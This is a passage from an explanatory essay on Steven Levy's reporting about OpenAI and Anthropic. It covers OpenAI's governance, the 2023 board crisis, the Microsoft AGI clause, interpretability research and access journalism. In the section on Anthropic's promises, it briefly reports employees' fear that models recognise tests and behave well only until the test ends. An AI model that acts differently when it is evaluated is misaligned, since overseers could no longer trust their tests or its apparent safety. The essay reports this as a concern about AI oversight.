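The limit of 100 times was so high that it would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which is roughly what its founders thought AGI would make it. In that case, most of the money would go to a charity with a duty to humanity.

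As a separate safeguard, OpenAI limited investors' control over its board. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested on these terms and got no board seat, but it still had influence. Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents describing Microsoft's new investment, wrote that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft" until Microsoft had earned back its capital and more.

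### The board crisis

The board used its power two months after Levy's cover story appeared. Its six members were Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the outsiders made up a majority.

- On Friday, November 17, 2023, they dismissed Altman on a video call and announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he quit the company that evening.
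- On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told the staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's safety practices, and described a breakdown in communication. Investors and executives pressed for Altman's return.
- On Sunday, Altman came back to the office to negotiate, wearing a visitor's badge. The talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Around midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.
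- On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said in public that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.
- On Tuesday, late in the evening, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on the board, where Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

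On Friday the structure had worked as its designers intended, allowing the nonprofit's directors to dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. But the company's value lay in its staff, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. If the directors had held out, they might have been left with almost no staff. The employees also had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board weakened its position further by refusing to explain what Altman had been less than candid about.

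### Altman as Levy and later reporters saw him

In his C_NCENTRATE interview that September, Levy had described Altman as someone who settled early on a vision of how technology could improve the future and pursued it with "single-minded commitment". Levy said Altman was mature enough to sit through things that bored him, "all for the mission". He gave no hint of a conflict at the top of the company.

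Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) drew on interviews with about 90 current and former employees. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that she traced Altman's firing largely to Sutskever and Murati, who believed he was putting revenue ahead of transparency. They acted too slowly and failed to win over other senior executives before the board fired him. Hao also confirmed Levy's impression that the staff held unusual beliefs. In 2023 Sutskever told his team that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI, because governments would badly want the technology, and that going into it would be optional.

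Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz were harsher in a 16,000-word New Yorker article in April 2026. It opens with Sutskever doubting that Altman should have his "finger on the button", according to Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026). The Trichordist's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* says the article draws on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, including memos by Sutskever and others that allege a pattern of misleading statements, particularly about safety and governance. In Klonick, Farrow and Marantz's podcast about the article, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), they discussed possible fraud, OpenAI's safety problems and Altman's dealings in the Gulf. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they gave a more cynical explanation for Altman's warnings about AI, arguing that calling a product dangerous turned out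 to be a very good way to sell it and an even better way to recruit.

Some of this evidence comes from interested parties. Sutskever compiled his memos as part of the case for removing Altman. A law firm that investigated the firing for OpenAI's new board attributed it to a loss of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Even so, several senior colleagues made similar complaints, some of them before the firing, when complaining could have hurt their careers.

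These accounts do not directly contradict Levy's, because he was describing what Altman wants and the others were asking whether people can believe what Altman says. Someone can care a great deal about a mission and still mislead colleagues who get in its way. But readers of a profile need to know both, and Levy's account largely leaves out the question of Altman's honesty. Timing is part of the reason, since the firing and the lawsuits that followed led people to talk and made documents public. Limited access was probably another. Sutskever, who appears in Levy's feature as the scientist who saw the promise of the Transformer, was unlikely to tell a visiting reporter that he had lost faith in his boss.

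### The AGI clause

In July 2025 Levy reported on a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's models once AGI was reached. The clause followed from OpenAI's original mission, since one company should not own the rights to AGI if it was supposed to benefit everyone. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license only "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

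OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The words "most" and "outperform" are open to dispute. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a definition that was easier to measure, which the technology news site The Information revealed in December 2024. Under that definition, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, a total of about $100 billion.

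The $100 billion profit test is an odd definition of intelligence, but it makes more sense as a contract term. A very profitable advertising system might pass while being unable to do most human jobs, and a system that could do all of them might fail if competitors drove its price down to nearly nothing. But the $100 billion was the sum of the investors' profit ceilings, so Microsoft could not lose the technology before OpenAI was capable of paying it in full. The test protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI but defeated much of the clause's purpose.

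OpenAI and Microsoft then dismantled it in two steps. As part of the restructuring in October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. More importantly, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to its models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, so reaching AGI could no longer cut Microsoft off from the models. Reaching AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its right to confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030.

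The second step came on April 27, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's license would no longer be exclusive and that the revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company, both took this to mean that the clause was dead. The announcement did not mention the confidential research methods, so a verdict on AGI may still matter for those. As of December 2026, the part of the clause that Levy wrote about, under which Microsoft would lose the models, no longer exists.

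### Nonprofit control after the restructuring

The restructuring also removed the limits on investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Investors now hold ordinary shares. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent.

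Whether the restructuring left the nonprofit better off depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Assume that the old ceilings totaled $500 billion and that there were no other claims. If the business eventually paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, but would receive $104 billion from a 26 percent stake. If the business paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $1.5 trillion under the old rules, but would receive $520 billion under the new ones. The foundation also has rights to further shares, which would narrow the gap. It still gave up the most in the case where OpenAI is extremely successful, which is the case the ceilings were written for. Fortune (2025) reported the same objection in general terms, that profits meant for charity might end up with investors, founders and employees.

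On paper, the foundation's control is strong. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar for a coalition of critics, Bracy (2026) explains that this control comes from a special share called Class N stock. The share gives the foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term that the company's articles do not define. The foundation would keep these powers even if it sold its entire 26 percent stake. California's attorney general approved the arrangement on condition that the foundation keep operating as a genuine nonprofit, and told the coalition that his office had an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

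The foundation's control is harder to judge in practice. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, describes the company as "technically" under a nonprofit. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors, including Altman, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. The 2023 board also had ample legal power, but it lost to the staff and Microsoft within five days. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and shareholders in a listed company would be another group with reason to resist nonprofit control. Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether the conversion was proper, because a jury found in May that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case.

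In December 2026 the foundation still formally controls OpenAI and is the largest charity in the United States by the value of its holdings, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and that the foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 0.02 percent of what it held. The 2025 grants are an early measure of its giving, since the restructuring took place only in late October and shares in a private company are hard to sell. The foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to helping society cope with the disruption AI may cause.

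## Anthropic, the newsletter and the debate over AI risk

Most of Levy's shorter commentary on AI appeared in Plaintext, his weekly WIRED newsletter. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he published a column called "How to Start an AI Panic" about a presentation in New York by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for its warnings about social media. According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, the pair opened by comparing AI to nuclear weapons in front of more than a hundred leaders from media, government and business, and Levy attacked them for sensationalism. In a summary quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, he wrote that we need to be thoughtful about introducing AI, but that it was "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse".

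The journalist Kara Swisher later challenged Harris about the presentation's claim that half of AI researchers saw a 10 percent chance of extinction. The figure came from one question in a survey of 4,271 experts, which only about 150 of them had answered. People who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer such a question, so the figure could easily have been misleading. But it held up better than the critics expected. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers later in 2023, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Most of the researchers they contacted did not reply, so the same worry applies, but less strongly.

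Harris also signed an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the same month. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the signers had failed to stop the labs but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. In May 2023, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (Goudarzi, 2023).

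These signers were harder to dismiss than Harris because they had built the technology. Techdirt argues, as Farrow and Marantz later did, that Altman's warnings were a form of marketing. Altman did have something to gain, which is a reason to check his claim but not evidence that it is false. Hinton, who had just left Google, had much less to gain.

### Believing the hype

A year later, in May 2024, Levy answered a different complaint from critics, that AI had stopped improving, in a column called "It's Time to Believe the AI Hype". OpenAI had just announced GPT-4o, which handled speech and images as well as text, and Google had shown Project Astra, an assistant that could talk about what it saw. According to a summary of the column, Best of AI's *It's Time to Believe the AI Hype* (2024), Levy rejected claims that progress had reached a plateau or was a sham, and thought it was not slowing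 down and would cause massive changes.

The following February, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that investors had spent about half a trillion dollars on a premise he had always doubted. In his view, "pure scaling" (building bigger models and training them on more data) had failed to produce AGI.

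Events have mostly supported Levy's view. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that experts had underestimated progress, and that the public and professional-level forecasters had underestimated it even more. Only the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

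Todd's forecasts were made about a year after Levy's column, so they do not test it directly. But if progress had stalled in 2024, people would not have been underestimating it in 2025. Marcus can still say that he was criticizing pure scaling, and that much of the later progress came from training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing time to answer. This fairly defends his claim about the method, but it does little to support the conclusion that the money had been wasted.

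Levy was more careful about AGI itself. Hassabis had given him odds and a range of years, but Levy told CJR in 2025 that he did not like to put time frames on it. "Even if it's twenty years, that's not long," he said, and forty years would still be huge. He is probably right about the historical importance, but a government has to choose a time frame to plan for, because it can train a generation of inspectors and negotiate treaties if it has forty years but needs emergency powers now if it has two.

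### Looking inside a model

In 2024 Levy also wrote about Anthropic's interpretability research, under the headline "AI Is a Black Box. Anthropic Figured Out a Way to Look Inside". The subtitle, listed in Gwern's *‘Anthropic’ directory*, said only that the researchers had "caught a glimpse".

The difficulty is that a single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, because the model represents far more concepts than it has units. Anthropic's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) therefore looks for features, patterns of activity across many units that each correspond to one concept. The researchers find them by dictionary learning, which trains a second, simpler network to describe what is happening in the first:

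1. Record the activity of one layer while the model reads text. Each word, or part of a word, gives a list of numbers, *x*.
2. Rebuild this list from a dictionary of features. Feature *i* has a fixed pattern *dᵢ* and a strength *fᵢ*, which is zero if the feature is absent. Leaving out a constant term, the rebuilt list is *x̂* = *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + …
3. Adjust the second network to make this total as small as possible:

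‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f₁* + *f₂* + …)

The first part is the error in reconstructing the activity. The second part is a penalty for using features, with λ setting its strength, so that the network represents each piece of text with as few features as possible.

In a model with only two units, the dictionary might contain the pattern (1, 0) for bridges, (0, 1) for San Francisco and (0.6, 0.8) for the Golden Gate Bridge. If the activity is (3, 4), the network could rebuild it exactly with bridges at strength 3 and San Francisco at strength 4, or with the Golden Gate Bridge at strength 5. It uses the Golden Gate Bridge because the total strength is then 5 instead of 7. In practice the features start out without names, and the researchers work out what each one means from the texts that activate it most.

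Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its chatbot models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at once. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers set that feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature represents the bridge, because changing it changed what the model did. But the features left as much as 35 percent of the variation in the layer's activity unexplained, and finding all the model's features would have taken far more computing power than training Claude had.

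Anthropic wanted this research for safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told TIME he hoped to examine a model "like scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone", since a dangerous system might give reassuring answers. In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo also quoted Chris Olah, who led the research, as saying the bet was "now starting to pay off".

The interpretability research has partly paid off. In a December 2026 update, Jack Lindsey wrote that the team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and toward safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Anthropic now monitors its products using tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

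### Inside Anthropic

Levy's main article about Anthropic, "If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born", came out on March 28, 2025. He sat in on meetings and interviewed Amodei several times. According to jsr6720's reader's note, *WIRED coverage of Anthropic's ambitions*, the article includes a short history of the founders' break with OpenAI.

Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president for research. He had helped discover that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and he worried that this meant anyone with enough money could build a powerful system. In late 2020 he and six senior colleagues resigned, and early the next year they founded Anthropic. Someone who spoke to Amodei at the time told Perrigo that he distrusted Altman and Brockman. When Perrigo asked Amodei about this, he would only say that he trusted his own co-founders.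 OpenAI's board fired Altman for a lack of candor three years after the resignations.

Anthropic's answer to why people who fear AI should build it is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". He compares the AI industry to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two labs earn 3 each if both test their models carefully and 1 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 5 and the careful lab earns nothing. Rushing earns a lab 5 instead of 3 if the other is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other rushes, so both rush and earn 1 each. Anthropic hopes to change these payoffs. If customers, employees and regulators reduced the earnings from rushing by more than 2, each lab would do better by testing carefully, whatever the other did.

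Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei thought holding Claude back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". In 2023 Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published similar policies, which is the best evidence that a race to the top can happen.

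The argument works well for the kinds of safety customers want. A bank will pay more for a model that does not leak its data. But the bank would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so it has little reason to pay extra for a model slightly less likely to cause one. Governments would have to impose that part of the penalty. Perrigo quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, who made much the same point and warned that voluntary policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

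Levy told CJR that Anthropic's staff kept bringing up Claude at meeting after meeting and treated it more or less as another employee, something he had not set out to find. The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?* similarly lists "collaborator", "friend" and "experimental patient" among the chatbot's roles at the company. This matters because people who work with Claude every day are well placed to notice its faults, but may also find it harder to suspect a colleague they like.

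Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, is one of the people responsible for Claude's character. She concluded that an AI should be flexible and not seem morally rigid. A fixed rule is easy to check but may fail in a case its author did not foresee. A model that uses judgment may handle that case well, but it may also reason its way to a bad decision.

The article also showed the company being evasive about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and was early to take AI risk seriously. Several of Anthropic's early employees and investors had ties to the movement, which lost much of its reputation when Sam Bankman-Fried, its most famous donor and an investor in Anthropic, went to prison for fraud. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, told Levy that she was no expert on effective altruism and thought the term was a bit outdated.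 Levy pointed out that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded one of the movement's best-known funding organizations and had joined Anthropic that January, a hiring Fortune (2025) had reported in February. Some effective altruists were annoyed and asked why the company could not simply admit the connection.

Anthropic's leaders are both frightened of AI and hopeful about it. Levy's headline recalls Amodei's prediction of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which might cure most diseases. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei turned to the dangers, but he asked readers to avoid "doomerism" and wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. The two attitudes are consistent, since a technology powerful enough to cure most diseases is probably also powerful enough to do great harm. Together they also make it easy for Anthropic to justify continuing,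 because it can cite the benefits as a reason to build AI and the dangers as a reason to build it before others do.

Levy took up this paradox again in a 2026 column, "The Only Thing Standing Between Humanity and AI Apocalypse Is … Claude?" According to AInauten's summary, Anthropic was betting that Claude could develop the wisdom to prevent disasters as models grew more powerful. But Claude's wisdom comes from its training, and if that training gives it bad values, its judgment about what is dangerous will probably be bad too. Anthropic therefore needs checks that do not depend on Claude's good character, and it has fewer of them than it hoped for because its interpretability tools are limited.

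### Anthropic's promises since 2025

The scaling policy has held up worst. In February 2026 TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop whenever its safeguards were not ready. Under the new version, it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone would leave less careful companies in front. This may be true, but it was just as true in 2023. A promise to slow down only when in the lead does not restrain the company in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

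Anthropic did better in its dispute with the Pentagon, which Levy discussed on the radio in March 2026 (WNYC's *The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff*). The company did not want the government to use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic could have avoided all this by giving in, so its principles mattered to it. Still, the dispute was about what customers may do with a model, so it is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would stop training a model it could not control.

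Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, said publicly that AI might wipe out humanity within a decade. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarizes an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. According to the investigation, employees of both companies feared that their unreleased systems were too powerful ever to release safely, and some wanted to halt all new training. One of their main worries was that models can recognize a test and behave well until it is over.

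In an essay responding to the September warnings, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. President Trump called the idea a "HOAX", and the labs kept training more powerful models. In November, just after Anthropic's record-breaking stock market debut, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, writing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure."

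The company has not yet had to choose between this promise and a large loss for its new shareholders. It has an unusual safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares and can appoint some of its directors. But Perrigo observed in 2024 that a small group still held power and answered to nobody outside. If the trustees and managers agreed to keep going, the worried employees could do little except resign.

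### Access reporting and its critics

Levy explained his method to CJR two months after the Anthropic feature appeared. He said he did not need a publicist to tell him that language models were important, because anyone who used them could see they did things computers could not do a few years earlier. When a company gives him access, he gives it a fair hearing and also talks to its critics. He thinks the result should record how the company works and what its people say, rather than be "a giant editorial attacking the sector", so that both its defenders and its critics can use the details.

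He gave his recent story about Microsoft as an example. It was mostly about the company's success, but he asked for interviews about its treatment of the rival software firm Slack and other conduct that regulators were investigating. He thought AI companies had their own reasons to cooperate, since they were "involved in something pretty scary" and wanted their stories told.

Columbia Journalism Review also interviewed the technology critic Max Read, who asked who benefits when journalists lend credibility to the industry's predictions, and wanted reporters to be precise about what those predictions mean. Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, went further, writing that anyone who repeats a story about how dangerous AI is helps its makers raise money.

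The events of 2026 make Doctorow's version hard to accept fully. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the labs were in "full panic" that September because the public disliked AI and the media were full of horror stories. Fortune (2026) reported that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The companies would not have been so alarmed if they profited from every frightening story. But the September warnings did not keep investors away from Anthropic's shares two months later, and fear seems to have helped the companies with investors even though it hurt them with voters.

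The exchange about effective altruism is a good example of what Levy has in mind. He printed what Daniela Amodei said next to facts that made it look evasive, and Anthropic's critics used it. But his access had the same limit at Anthropic as at OpenAI, where he gave no hint of Sutskever's doubts about Altman. Axios promised anonymity to worried employees and learned what they thought of their bosses. Anonymous interviews are better than Levy's method for learning what people at a company are afraid to say, though his method is better for learning how they think.

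Levy also has a financial interest opposed to the companies'. He sits on the council of the Authors Guild, whose lawsuit could affect what authors like him earn. He called the case "a jump ball".

WIRED has become more hostile to the industry. Battelle (2025), in *Wired's Backbone Stiffens*, quotes its editor, Katie Drummond, who wrote that the magazine had once seen its staff as "chroniclers, even champions" of technology and was now profoundly concerned about the industry's complicity in Trump's actions. Karpf, in *If you still don't understand why Wired covers politics*, traces the confrontational reporting to an earlier editor, Nicholas Thompson. The magazine has lost some access as a result. Mark Zuckerberg has not given Levy an interview since Levy's book on Facebook came out in 2020. The company told Levy afterwards that he had done a fair job and that nobody would ever get such access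 again.

*No Fanboys Need Apply* (Greenwell, 2026) reports that WIRED gained more than 200,000 subscribers in a year, after its reporting on how Elon Musk and a group of young engineers made cuts across the federal government. The magazine also started five weekly newsletters for subscribers only in July 2025, according to *Wired is launching five newsletters, audio versions of articles* (Roush, 2025). With that many paying readers, WIRED can risk offending the companies it covers, though an article like Levy's on Anthropic still requires a company to grant access.
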